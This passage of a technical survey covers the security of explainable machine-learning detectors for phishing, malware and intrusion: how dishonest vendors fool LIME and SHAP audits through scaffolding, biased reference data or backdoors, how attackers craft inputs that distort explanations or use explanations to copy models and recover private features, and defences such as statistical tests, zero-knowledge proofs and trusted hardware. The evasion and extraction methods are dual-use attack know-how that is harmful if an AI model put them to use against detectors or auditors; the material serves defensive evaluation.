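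The successes also need some caution. In the phishing dataset, all 134,850 harmless addresses use HTTPS, while about half of the phishing addresses don't. Real web traffic isn't divided so clearly, so a model trained on this data will rely on HTTPS more than a commercial detector would. In the intrusion dataset, Mia and Pritom created the yes-or-no feature for failed logins from a count of failed logins. The count is also one of the model's features, so an analyst could still find a closely related reason in the explanation. The paper shows one detailed example per attack, covers only tabular data and three types of explainer, and includes no very large datasets or models. It also doesn't test whether the false explanations would mislead an analyst.

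Even so, this is the most direct evidence that methods developed to hide discrimination also work on detectors. Customers should focus their checks on the four attacks that succeeded.

### Fixing the explainer and its settings

Some explainers let a dishonest operator choose among many explanations without any special attack. LIME uses random inputs, so the operator could run it 50 times and report the most convenient result. The operator could also change the number of test inputs or the measure of closeness.

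To prevent this, the customer and vendor should agree on the explainer's version, its settings and the way it draws random numbers. Each stored explanation should record these details, along with the input and the versions of the model and the reference data. Anyone with the same materials can then repeat the calculation, and if the result differs by more than a rounding error, something has changed. The signed manifest from the previous section can cover the explainer's files, but a signature doesn't show which settings the operator used for an alert.

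Repeating a calculation won't expose scaffolding, because the wrapper will give the same false answers again. Fixed settings may help the attacker, who can train the detector on the kind of artificial inputs the customer will send. Varying the settings slightly doesn't help either, as the deception worked just as well when Slack and colleagues changed how LIME measures closeness or how many reference points SHAP uses. A customer should therefore use a fixed explainer for everyday alerts and keep a different one, unknown to the vendor, for audits.

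### Keeping and testing the reference data

Biased sampling works because the company under audit supplies the reference data. The customer can prevent this by drawing its own reference data, such as a random sample of links from its mail system, and not letting the vendor choose or edit it. The sample still has to suit the question, because almost any small company's website will look unusual if the sample contains only links to well-known shops.

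SHAP's method for tree-based models can also work without reference data, by using counts of how many training records reached each branch. This removes the risk of tampering with the reference data, but a dishonest vendor could alter the counts instead. The counts are stored with the model, which doesn't need them to make decisions, so altering them wouldn't change its verdicts.

If the vendor has to supply the reference data, the customer can at least test it. The Wald test, which Mia and Pritom recommend against biased sampling, checks whether the average score of the supplied records is plausible for a random sample:

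W = (average of the sample − average of all records) / (σ / √M)

Here σ is the spread of the scores and M is the number of records in the sample. In the phishing example, if the features are independent, σ is about 1.21, so the average of 100 records normally varies by about 0.12. The crude selection moved the average from 0.15 to 1.35, a shift almost ten times as large, so the test easily detects it. The careful selection has the right average, so W is zero and the test does not detect it.

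The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all the scores, not just their average. It would catch the careful selection, because 57% of the honest reference sites score zero or less, compared with 20% of the selected ones. But Laberge and colleagues designed their attack to keep the whole score distribution close to the original. They gave the auditor both tests, set to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of honest samples, and the tests consistently missed the attack. Passing the Wald test is therefore weak evidence that a sample is honest.

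Testing the features as well as the scores should work better, because anyone who can see the column would notice a jump from 20% to 80% young domains. For a linear model with independent features, a Shapley value depends on the reference data only through that feature's average, so an attacker who has to keep the average at 0.2 can't move the value from 1.6. More complicated models give the attacker more room to change the value. The customer also needs trustworthy averages to compare with, and in Laberge and colleagues' scenario the auditor had only the scores for the full dataset.

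### Catching different treatment of artificial inputs

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents a check for scaffolding that needs only the model's decisions. The auditor first collects real records that the vendor is unlikely to have seen and runs the model on them. For any other input, the check finds the most similar real records and tests whether the model classified them the same way. If the model flags an artificial link but cleared nearly all of its closest real neighbours, that decision is suspicious.

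The program CAD-Detect makes this comparison for many real and artificial inputs. Every model has borderline cases, so some decisions in both groups will be suspicious, but a much higher rate among the artificial inputs suggests a wrapper. A second program, CAD-Defend, discards the suspicious artificial inputs and computes the explanation from the rest. On data about people, the two programs detected scaffolding and restored the hidden features to LIME and SHAP explanations.

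The check can't find a deception that works the same way on real and artificial inputs. When Kumar and Kasyap tested CAD-Detect, it flagged every wrapper but missed all the models with the deception trained into their weights.

Another option is to send the model more realistic inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer cite three modified explainers that weakened scaffolding in this way. One of them, a version of LIME called CLIME, follows rules written by experts. For the phishing detector, a rule could forbid any test link that has a trusted certificate but no HTTPS. Such rules are easy to write for four yes-or-no features but much harder for the 2,351 features in a malware dataset.

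### Running a second explainer

Like a backdoor, a wrapper designed to fool one explainer may fail against another. Slack and colleagues found that wrappers built for LIME didn't work against SHAP, while those built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Baniecki and Biecek describe an image example in which an attacker falsified one type of explanation, but the average of three other types stayed closer to the truth.

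A prepared attacker can fool more than one explainer. Mia and Pritom trained their scaffolding detector on artificial inputs from both LIME and SHAP and fooled both. They also tried LIME and a second version of SHAP as defences against score reordering, and both missed the hidden feature too. The customer should therefore keep its choice of second explainer secret and run it without the vendor's help, because otherwise both explanations come from the same untrusted source.

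Explainers often disagree even without tampering, so the customer needs to know how much disagreement is normal. It could measure this on a few hundred alerts from a model it trusts and investigate the vendor's model if the explainers disagree much more often on that model.

The customer can also look for pairs of real links that differ in only one feature. If two links differ only in the age of their domains and their scores are 3.0 and 1.0, domain age affects the score, even if the explanation leaves it out. Because the links are real, a wrapper should not classify them as artificial. Such pairs are easy to find with four features but rare with thousands, so this is a spot check and can't replace an explainer.

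### Proving an explanation without showing the model

All these checks take many queries and some expertise. A customer may instead want proof that one explanation is genuine, even when the vendor refuses to reveal its model. Two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, can provide this.

A commitment is a short string that the vendor computes from the model's weights and publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the vendor can't later find different weights that match it. The vendor of the phishing detector could commit to the weights 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5 in January, and would have to use them for every link until it announced a new version. A commitment also works for customers of a cloud service, who can't check a signature on the model's files.

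A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Here the statement would be that the committed weights, run through LIME with the agreed settings, give this explanation for this link. The vendor can always produce a valid proof if the statement is true, and has only a negligible chance of convincing the customer if it is false. The customer learns nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and the explanation already reveal, although for the four-feature phishing model those can reveal all the weights.

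Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that does this for LIME, and describe it as the first to prove explanations. It works as follows:

1. The vendor commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The explainer's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The customer sends an input together with a random number of its own.
3. The vendor's program combines the two numbers and uses the result to generate LIME's artificial inputs. Neither side can steer the choice, so the vendor can't rerun LIME until it likes the answer.
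4. The program scores the artificial inputs, fits LIME's small linear model and produces the explanation.
5. It generates a proof that it carried out these steps correctly with the committed weights.
6. The customer's program checks the proof.

Proving every step of LIME directly would take too long, so ExpProof uses shortcuts. It looks up values of the exponential function, which LIME uses to measure closeness, in a table. For the linear fit, it proves that the error is close to the lowest possible instead of proving how the program found the fit. A standard formula gives a lower limit on the error of any fit. If the reported fit has an error of 0.52 and the lower limit is 0.51, no other fit can reduce the error by more than 0.01.

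Yadav and colleagues tested the system on income and credit data with 14 to 23 features, using 300 artificial inputs per explanation. They ran it on a server with 64 processors but did not deliberately split the work among them. The table gives results for small neural networks and one version of LIME. BorderLIME is a variant that first looks for the nearest input with a different decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

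| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kB | 18.3 kB |

Across all versions of standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. Checking is therefore fast enough for customers' everyday use, but generating proofs is too slow for vendors. At 1.17 minutes per proof, one server working this way could prove only about 1,200 explanations a day.

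The models were also tiny, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests. The proof would take longer for a larger detector, because it has to cover the model's answer to every artificial input. Converting the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that proof software requires reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point. None of the tests used security data.

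A customer doesn't need a proof for every alert. It could store all explanations and later demand proofs for a random few, or for those that led to an important decision. The vendor would have to answer honestly each time, since it couldn't predict which explanations the customer would pick. Both sides would need to keep the inputs and random numbers until the customer asks for proofs.

Faster proof systems would make wider use practical. Research in this area has mostly dealt with proving a model's decisions, though some teams have also proved how a model was trained, how accurate it is, or whether it treats groups fairly. A buyer should ask for timings with the explainer it plans to use, on a model as large as its own. ExpProof covers only LIME, so SHAP or Integrated Gradients would need their own proof programs.

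### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of this kind stops the operator from explaining a substitute model, changing the settings or reordering the scores. It also makes scaffolding harder. ExpProof assumes that the model's general structure is public, so a vendor that declares a small neural network can't secretly add a second model and a detector for artificial inputs.

But the vendor can still train a dishonest model and commit to it. A model altered with Makrut would pass the check, because LIME produces the false explanation even when it is run correctly. A model with a backdoor would also pass. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a separate proof of how the vendor trained the model. Even that proof would show only that the vendor followed the stated procedure on the stated data, which could be poisoned.

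Poor reference data causes a similar problem. A proof for SHAP could show that the vendor used the 100 reference records it had committed to, but not that those records were chosen fairly. If the vendor had carefully selected them, as in the phishing example, the customer would receive a valid proof that "young domain" contributes 0.4. The customer should therefore supply the reference data, or agree on it before the vendor commits to it.

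The proof also starts from the features extracted for a web page, so it doesn't check whether those features are right. If the program that looks up a domain's age returns the wrong answer, the proof will still confirm that the explanation was computed correctly from that answer.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep out even the computer's administrator. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A customer can check the signature over the network and compare the hash with the expected one.

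For an explainable detector, the protected area would need to hold the model, the explainer, the settings and the reference data, and the hash would have to cover all of them. The program could also create a signing key there and use it to sign each explanation. An intruder with administrator rights could still shut the service down, but shouldn't be able to swap the model or edit an explanation without invalidating the signature.

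This approach usually slows the explainer down far less than zero-knowledge proofs do. The explainer also runs as ordinary software, so the vendor can use SHAP or a large model without rewriting it for a proof system. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the hardware's design. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, for example by measuring how long operations take or by tampering with a computer's memory. The risk is greatest when the vendor is dishonest, because it owns the machine and can open it.

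The customer also has to know which hash to expect. If the vendor supplies it, attestation proves only that the vendor is running the program it chose, which might include a scaffolding wrapper. An independent auditor could examine the code, model and reference data in confidence and publish the hash of the version it approved. Every update would need another review, and malware detectors change often, so the customer and vendor would have to agree on which updates can wait for a review.

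Explanations still have to travel from the protected area to the analyst, so the console should check the signature each time it displays an explanation, including old ones from the ticket system, and show a clear warning if the check fails. Otherwise, a malicious analyst could edit a ticket without anyone noticing.

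## Resisting inputs designed to distort the explanation

Signatures, proofs and trusted hardware can confirm that an explanation came from the approved explainer and model. They don't stop an outsider from choosing an input whose correctly computed explanation is misleading. The obvious attacker is a criminal with a copy of the product, because they can change only the files, messages or network traffic that reach the detector.

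### Steering the decision and the explanation together

An attacker who has a copy of a neural-network detector can treat the task as a search. In the method Noppel uses, the attacker starts from a real input x and looks for an altered input x̃ that minimises

(1 − γ) × L_pred(x̃) + γ × L_expl(x̃)

L_pred is low when the detector makes the decision the attacker wants, and L_expl is low when the explanation is close to the one the attacker wants. The attacker sets γ between 0 and 1 to balance the two, much like λ in the backdoor training. The attacker can falsify the explanation alone or together with the decision, and setting γ to 0 gives ordinary evasion.

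In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker's program calculates how each feature affects the total, moves every feature a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, pulls back any feature that has gone past a set limit, and repeats.

Explanations take longer to falsify than decisions. In Noppel's tests on images, the decisions changed quickly, but the false explanations needed at least 200 steps to get as close as they could to the target. A tester who stops after ten steps could easily conclude that the explanations are robust. A badly chosen L_pred can also make them look robust. When Noppel used it to reward any wrong decision, the reward kept growing until it outweighed the explanation part, and only 22.6% of attacks on undefended models produced the target explanation. Aiming for the most likely wrong class instead raised this to 99.3%.

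An attacker can also tamper with both the training data and later inputs. In Noppel's composite attack, the attacker poisons the training data to plant an ordinary backdoor, then alters the rest of each triggered input so that the explanation points away from the trigger. The attacker needs no control over the training process and can give each input its own false explanation. The attack worked on small photographs when the attacker had access to the finished model, but the altered photographs did not distort other models' explanations. If a filter removes the alterations, the trigger still causes the false decision, though the explanation may then reveal the trigger.

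### How curvature makes explanations unstable

The four-feature phishing model partly resists inputs designed to distort its explanations. Its score is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every link, and an attacker cannot change a plain gradient explanation by choosing a different link. A neural network's score is nonlinear, so its gradient varies with the input and can change quickly where the score curves sharply.

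Suppose one part of a network adds to the score only when an address is longer than some cut-off. Let u be the length relative to the cut-off, in scaled units. With the ReLU function, the slope is 0 below the cut-off and 1 above it. Two addresses that differ by one character can therefore get almost the same score, while length counts for nothing in one explanation and for a great deal in the other. Softplus is a smooth version of the same function:

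s(u) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βu))

A large β gives a sharp bend, close to ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle one. The table shows what happens when u rises from −0.1 to 0.1.

| β | Slope before | Slope after | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.1 |

The score rises by the same amount in both rows, but the explanation changes about twenty times as much with the sharp bend.

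With many features, the Hessian matrix H describes the curvature. Each of its entries gives how quickly one feature's slope changes as another feature changes. Adding up these changes along a straight line from x to x̃ gives a limit on how far a gradient explanation can move:

‖∇f(x̃) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x̃ − x‖ × ∫₀¹ ‖H(x + t(x̃ − x))‖_F dt

The left side is the change in the explanation. The right side is the distance between the inputs multiplied by the average size of the Hessian along the path between them. The size is the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries. In the example with β = 1, the curvature never exceeds 0.25, so a move of 0.2 can change the slope by at most 0.05. With β = 100, the curvature reaches 25 and the bound becomes 5, which doesn't constrain a slope that always lies between 0 and 1.

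Noppel cautions that the bound covers plain gradients with their signs intact, and that for many explainers nobody knows whether a similar bound holds. GradCAM, for instance, also depends on the network's internal activations. The bound doesn't help with tree-based detectors, because their scores change in steps and have no useful gradient.

### A changed file must still run

The bound depends on the distance between two inputs. Image researchers limit that distance because a person might notice a larger change to a picture. Nobody inspects a program's bytes this way, but altered malware must still run, just as a phishing page must still fool its victim and a network connection must still follow its protocol.

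These limits don't match a limit on distance from the original program. Adding a thousand unused strings puts a program far from the original but leaves it working, while changing one byte of an instruction may break it. Noppel's list of constraints on attackers includes two that suit malware better: the attacker can alter only certain features, or can only increase their values.

Features also depend on one another. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) notes that the number of packets in a connection constrains the number of bytes. If an attack program changes the two separately, it could create a record of ten packets and 150 bytes. No real IPv4 connection could produce that record, because it averages 15 bytes per packet and the header alone takes at least 20.

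An experiment that alters feature values freely measures how fragile the model's function is, not what a real attacker can do. It can overstate the danger by counting impossible inputs as successes, or understate it because a real attacker may make much larger changes to the features that are easy to control. To show that an attack is practical, researchers have to build the altered file, check that it still works, and extract its features again. The check is necessary because editing can break the file, as it did with some of the malware in Severi and colleagues' poisoning study.

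### Five attacks on four security datasets

In their July 2026 study, Rajhans and Khawarey altered feature values freely. The study covers phishing pages, general network traffic (UNSW-NB15), traffic from small connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). The models were a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

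Two of the five attacks, PGD and its single-step version FGSM, need gradients, so Rajhans and Khawarey used them only on the neural network. They attacked the trees with three methods that need only the model's outputs. ZOO estimates gradients by changing one feature slightly at a time. Square Attack changes random groups of features and keeps the changes that push the model towards a mistake. HopSkipJump searches for the boundary between two decisions using only the model's final decision. The attacks could change each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations. All five are designed to change the decision, and any change in the explanation is a side effect.

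The study reports two scores. The Robustness Index is the model's average accuracy as the permitted change ε rises from 0 to 0.3. The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) applies a similar idea to SHAP values:

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) × ∫₀^ε_max D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

D(ε) is the average absolute change in the SHAP values when the attacker may move each feature by ε. In the table, the attack columns show the Robustness Index, and the ESI is calculated on inputs altered with ZOO.

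| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
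| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

The ZOO attack failed against XGBoost on phishing pages, so XGBoost's score of 0.980 under ZOO, nearly equal to its accuracy with no attack, doesn't show that it is robust. Suppose a tree tests whether an address has at least 54 characters, and the address has 40. Changing the length to 40.01 leads to the same branch and the same output, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero. With nearly all slopes at zero, ZOO's search direction is more or less random. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference on the phishing data. Square Attack, which doesn't estimate slopes, reduced the score to 0.362. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment five times, the gap between the scores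 under the two attacks averaged at least 0.53 on every dataset.

The neural network had a milder version of the same problem. PGD should be stronger than FGSM, but it did less damage at first because its ten steps of 0.01 could change a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the permitted maximum. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD did more damage than FGSM. A buyer who reads that a detector is robust should ask which attack the vendor used, with which settings, and whether that attack can work on that kind of model.

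**What the ESI measures.** The formula divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum, so it describes the shape of the drift and not its size. Suppose the SHAP values of model A drift by 0, 0.05 and 0.10 as ε goes from 0 to 0.15 to 0.30, and those of model B drift by 0, 0.009 and 0.010. A gets an ESI of 0.5 and B gets 0.3, although B's explanations changed far less at every step. Something like this happened on the encrypted traffic. Under Square Attack, XGBoost's SHAP values drifted about ten times as much as the random forest's, yet XGBoost got the better ESI, 0.176 against 0.093. (The software also reports SHAP values for the two models in different units, which makes even the tenfold gap hard to interpret.)

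Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the ESI is relative, but they still read XGBoost's low values as a sign that its explanations are more fragile. The evidence for this is thin, because the random forest had the higher ESI in all five repetitions on UNSW-NB15 but in only three of five on NF-ToN-IoT. It is safer to conclude only that SHAP values can shift while the decision stays the same. It is unclear whether an analyst would have noticed, because the ESI doesn't record whether the top few reasons changed order.

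The limit of 0.3 standard deviations is too small to change a yes-or-no feature from "no" to "yes". Such a feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the change takes at least two standard deviations, nearly seven times the limit. A smaller change gives a value such as 0.15, which no page can have. Mia and Pritom's failed input attacks produced similarly impossible values. Rajhans and Khawarey describe their phishing features as having two or three possible values, and if so, none of their altered inputs could come from a real page. They leave realistic constraints to future work.

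### Smoother models, averaged explanations and guarantees

The curvature bound suggests that a smoother model would better resist these inputs. A developer can replace ReLU with Softplus, which slows the detector slightly, or add a penalty for curvature during training. Calculating the whole Hessian is rarely practical. For the 2,351 features of the EMBER malware dataset, it has more than 5.5 million entries per file, so developers use approximations or penalise large weights, which limits the curvature indirectly. The vendor has to make these changes because they involve modifying or retraining the model.

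A customer who can't change the model can average its explanations instead. SmoothGrad averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, which makes input attacks harder. But it is slow, so Noppel prefers smooth activation functions. Averaging also suits images better than security data, because many noisy copies of security data can't exist in reality, like LIME's artificial inputs. Another proposal projects each explanation onto the directions in which real data vary, which should reduce the influence of impossible combinations of feature values.

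Certification, unlike either of these approaches, gives a guarantee about the explanation of a particular alert. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each one. For a given input, a program can calculate how far the features can move in any direction before they reach the edge of the piece. Within that distance, the plain gradient explanation can't change. Randomised smoothing queries the model with many noisy copies of the input and gives a looser guarantee, that with high probability a minimum number of the top features will stay on the list if the input moves no more than a fixed distance.

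These guarantees cover gradient explanations, and Noppel lists extending them to other explainers as an open problem. A certificate for one input also doesn't carry over to the next, since a distance that is safe for one file may be too large for another. A more basic problem arises for malware detectors that record each web address in an Android app as 0 or 1. Adding one address moves the app by a distance of 1, so a certificate for any smaller distance doesn't cover the addition of even one address. The ten-address trigger in Noppel's Android experiment moves an app by about 3.2.

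### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model at each step, then trains it to give the right answer on the altered inputs. The ordinary version covers only the model's decisions. In an explanation-specific version, the developer also attacks the explanations and penalises the model when they change, so it seems natural to expect this version to protect them better.

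Noppel compared ordinary and explanation-specific defences on CIFAR-10 photographs, with GradCAM as the explainer. The attacker wanted every explanation to highlight the same square. Noppel set the cut-off for a successful attack using seven people's judgements of which explanations looked close enough to the square. He tuned the attacks separately for each defended model, with full access to it. The table shows the results when the attacker preserved the model's decision and changed only the explanation. PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are ordinary methods, and the versions marked X are Noppel's explanation-specific extensions. RAR is an older explanation-specific method. ATEX and CRC are meant to steady the gradients without using worst-case inputs.

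| Training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Explanations fooled | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 757 |
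| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 120 |

The three ordinary methods reduced the fooling rate to almost 0%, although none of them used attacks on explanations in training. Three of the four explanation-specific methods failed, despite needing more than six times as much computation. A model could also pass this test by giving every picture the same explanation, so Noppel compared the explanations of unaltered pictures before and after training. The ordinary methods changed these only moderately. He leaves open why they work so well, but one possibility is that training on worst-case inputs makes the decision function less sharply curved, which would also make its gradients more stable.

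The defences make the model less accurate on unaltered pictures. The undefended model misclassified about 8 in every 100, and the ordinary methods raised this to between 20 and 25. The X-TRADES version in the table lost only about four percentage points of accuracy, but it was trained only against attacks that preserve the decision. When the attacker changed the decision as well, it got only about 3% of decisions right.

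The ordinary methods were also vulnerable to such dual attacks. Almost none of the explanations matched the square, but the models made the right decision on only 32% to 38% of the attacked pictures. In the other cases, an analyst would see a more or less genuine explanation of a wrong decision.

This comparison covers only images, and GradCAM needs a convolutional network, which many malware and intrusion detectors don't use. Rajhans and Khawarey tried adversarial training on security data. It raised the neural network's Robustness Index by 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered its accuracy by 2% to 4%. For the tree-based models, they added inputs altered by Square Attack to the training data. XGBoost's score against that attack on phishing pages rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of accuracy, while the random forest's fell from 0.769 to 0.720. Their study doesn't replicate Noppel's result,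 because they measured only decisions and didn't recalculate the ESI. A vendor who wants to rely on that result should first test the explanations of its own detector, using altered files that still run.

### A detector that produces its own explanations

A developer can also choose a model whose explanation is part of the decision. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, published such a design, called XSEC, in August 2026. During training, XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns of, say, phishing or harmless pages. Each prototype comes with a mask that selects a few features. XSEC then handles a new input in four steps:

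1. It applies each mask, keeping only the selected features.
2. A neural network converts each selection into a short list of numbers.
3. XSEC compares each list with the matching prototype and gives it a similarity score.
4. A final layer makes the decision from these scores alone.

To explain a decision, XSEC adds up the masks of the chosen class's best-matching prototypes, weighting each mask by its prototype's similarity score: w = Σ sᵢmᵢ. Suppose a link matches one phishing prototype with a score of 2.0 and another with a score of 1.0. The first mask selects "young domain" and "no HTTPS", and the second selects "young domain" and "long URL". The weights are then 3.0 for "young domain", 2.0 for "no HTTPS" and 1.0 for "long URL".

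XSEC's masks don't change after training, so an attacker who alters the input can't give weight to a feature that no mask includes. The attacker can still change which prototypes match best, which changes the reasons an analyst reads. XSEC also limits how much the lists of numbers can change when the input changes slightly, which should make this attack harder.

XSEC was less accurate than a conventional neural network on four of five security datasets, by at most 2.25 percentage points, and equally accurate on the fifth. The differences in false alarms were larger. In the phishing dataset, XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless pages, compared with 3.8% for the conventional network. For PDF files the rates were 0.7% and 0.1%, a difference that would matter in a mail system that scans thousands of attachments a day.

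Shreekumar and colleagues report perfect "stability", but they mean only that the same input always gets the same explanation. Integrated Gradients also scores perfectly on that measure, and so would an explainer that an attacker could easily fool.

In a separate test, the team adapted an existing attack to change explanations on the phishing data while preserving the decision. The attack preserved nearly every decision, and the similarity between the explanations before and after was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME, where 1 means no change. However, LIME's explanations vary even without an attack. Two LIME runs on the same phishing pages shared only 56% of their top ten features on average. The paper doesn't separate this natural variation from the effect of the attack, so the gap between the two scores probably overstates XSEC's advantage.

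PGD, an ordinary attack on the decision, also worked, succeeding on 52% of the phishing samples when it could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Even without an attack, an accurate explanation may reveal a weak rule. In the intrusion data, XSEC relied heavily on "time to live", which an attacker can choose, and it classified one malicious connection as harmless when its time to live was typical of harmless traffic.

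Shreekumar and colleagues didn't design an attack around XSEC's masks and prototypes. Such an attack might search for inputs that leave the decision unchanged but match a prototype whose mask contains only harmless-looking features. The researchers say their results don't establish robustness against attacks adapted to the design, and they leave those tests to future work.

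## What explanations reveal to an attacker

The criminal with a copy of the product and the thief of stored reports can both learn from explanations by reading them, without tampering with anything. A signature or a proof of honesty doesn't stop them, and even helps a little by assuring them that the explanation is accurate.

Attackers may want to copy the model (model extraction), find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), reconstruct a private record (model inversion), or learn how to get malicious files and traffic past the detector.

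### How much the explanation adds

An attacker who receives an explanation usually receives a decision too, and can often learn a lot from decisions alone. The harm done by the explanation is therefore the difference it makes to the attacker's success. Oksuz and colleagues write this as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of attack A, o is the prediction the service returns, e is the explanation, K is whatever else the attacker knows, and Q is the number of queries. The two terms may differ only in e.

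How much an explanation helps an attacker depends heavily on what the service already returns. For the four-feature phishing model, if the service returns scores, a gradient explanation only reduces the queries an attacker needs from five to one. If the service returns just "alert" or "no alert", the same explanation allows an attack that would otherwise be impossible.

Many studies don't isolate how much explanations help an attacker. In a 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker used explanations to choose which parts of a picture to alter, then watched how the model's confidence fell. The attack did much better than older ones, but a version without explanations also improved on them substantially, so part of the gain came from querying the model repeatedly about each picture. A 2022 experiment by Yan and colleagues is easier to interpret because they copied image classifiers both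 with and without explanations. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on the easiest dataset and up to 9.25 on another.

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations, and in their tables they label only one, by Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021), as using security data. Most of the figures below for copying models and extracting private data therefore come from other fields.

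### Working backwards from Shapley values

For a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its reference average: φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ). Anyone who knows three of these four quantities can calculate the fourth.

A caller who submits a link knows its features. If the caller also knows the reference averages, the explanation gives away every weight:

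wᵢ = φᵢ / (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

| Feature | Shapley value | Feature minus average | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young domain | 1.6 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 2.0 |
| No HTTPS | 0.7 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Long URL | −0.2 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Trusted certificate | 0.75 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −1.5 |

Keeping the averages secret barely helps, because the attacker needs only one extra query to recover them. The caller can submit a second link that differs from the first in every feature, with an old domain, HTTPS, a long address and a trusted certificate. Its Shapley values are −0.4, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.75. For "young domain", the value falls from 1.6 to −0.4 as the feature goes from 1 to 0, so the weight must be 2.0. The caller can find the other three weights in the same way and then work out the averages.

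Now suppose the attacker knows the weights and averages and steals a report about somebody else's link. The formula also works in that direction:

xᵢ = φᵢ / wᵢ + x̄ᵢ

| Feature | Value in the stolen report | Calculation | Recovered feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young domain | 1.6 | 1.6 / 2.0 + 0.2 | 1 |
| No HTTPS | −0.3 | −0.3 / 1.0 + 0.3 | 0 |
| Long URL | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 + 0.4 | 1 |
| Trusted certificate | −0.75 | −0.75 / −1.5 + 0.5 | 1 |

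The attacker learns that the colleague's link had a long address and led to a young domain with HTTPS and a trusted certificate, but does not learn the address itself. A model with more features would reveal more. The calculation cannot recover any feature with a weight of zero, because its Shapley value is always zero. Commercial detectors are rarely linear and SHAP software often estimates the values, so attackers usually get approximate answers.

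### Copying the model

A copy of the model lets an attacker test malware without sending the vendor any suspicious files. The copy has to make the same mistakes as the original for this to work, so the attacker cares less about accuracy than about fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree.

Gradients reveal the most information per query. In a 2019 experiment by Milli and colleagues, summarised by Oksuz and colleagues, a copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when the service returned only labels. A gradient reveals more because it contains a number for each of the picture's 784 pixels, while a label is a single digit. For two larger networks of the time, gradients still cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, though the copies were less accurate.

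Milli and colleagues also showed mathematically that, under their assumptions, an attacker can recover a two-layer ReLU network with h hidden units from a number of gradient queries that grows as h log h. With labels alone, the number grows at least as fast as d × h, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 100 hidden units and the 2,351 features of the EMBER malware dataset would take a few hundred gradient queries to recover, compared with about 235,000 label queries.

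Copying a large network still takes millions of queries. In 2024, Miura and colleagues copied an image classifier without any of its training images. The copy needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy with gradients, and 20 million without them. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which process the raw gradient, helped the attack on two datasets but were less effective on a third.

**Counterfactuals** show where the decision changes. Suppose a phishing detector is a small decision tree that flags any domain younger than 30 days. An attacker submits a link with a 10-day-old domain, and the closest counterfactual, the same link with a 30-day-old domain, reveals the cut-off in one query. If the attacker saw only verdicts, finding the cut-off among 1,024 possible values by repeatedly halving the range would take 10 queries.

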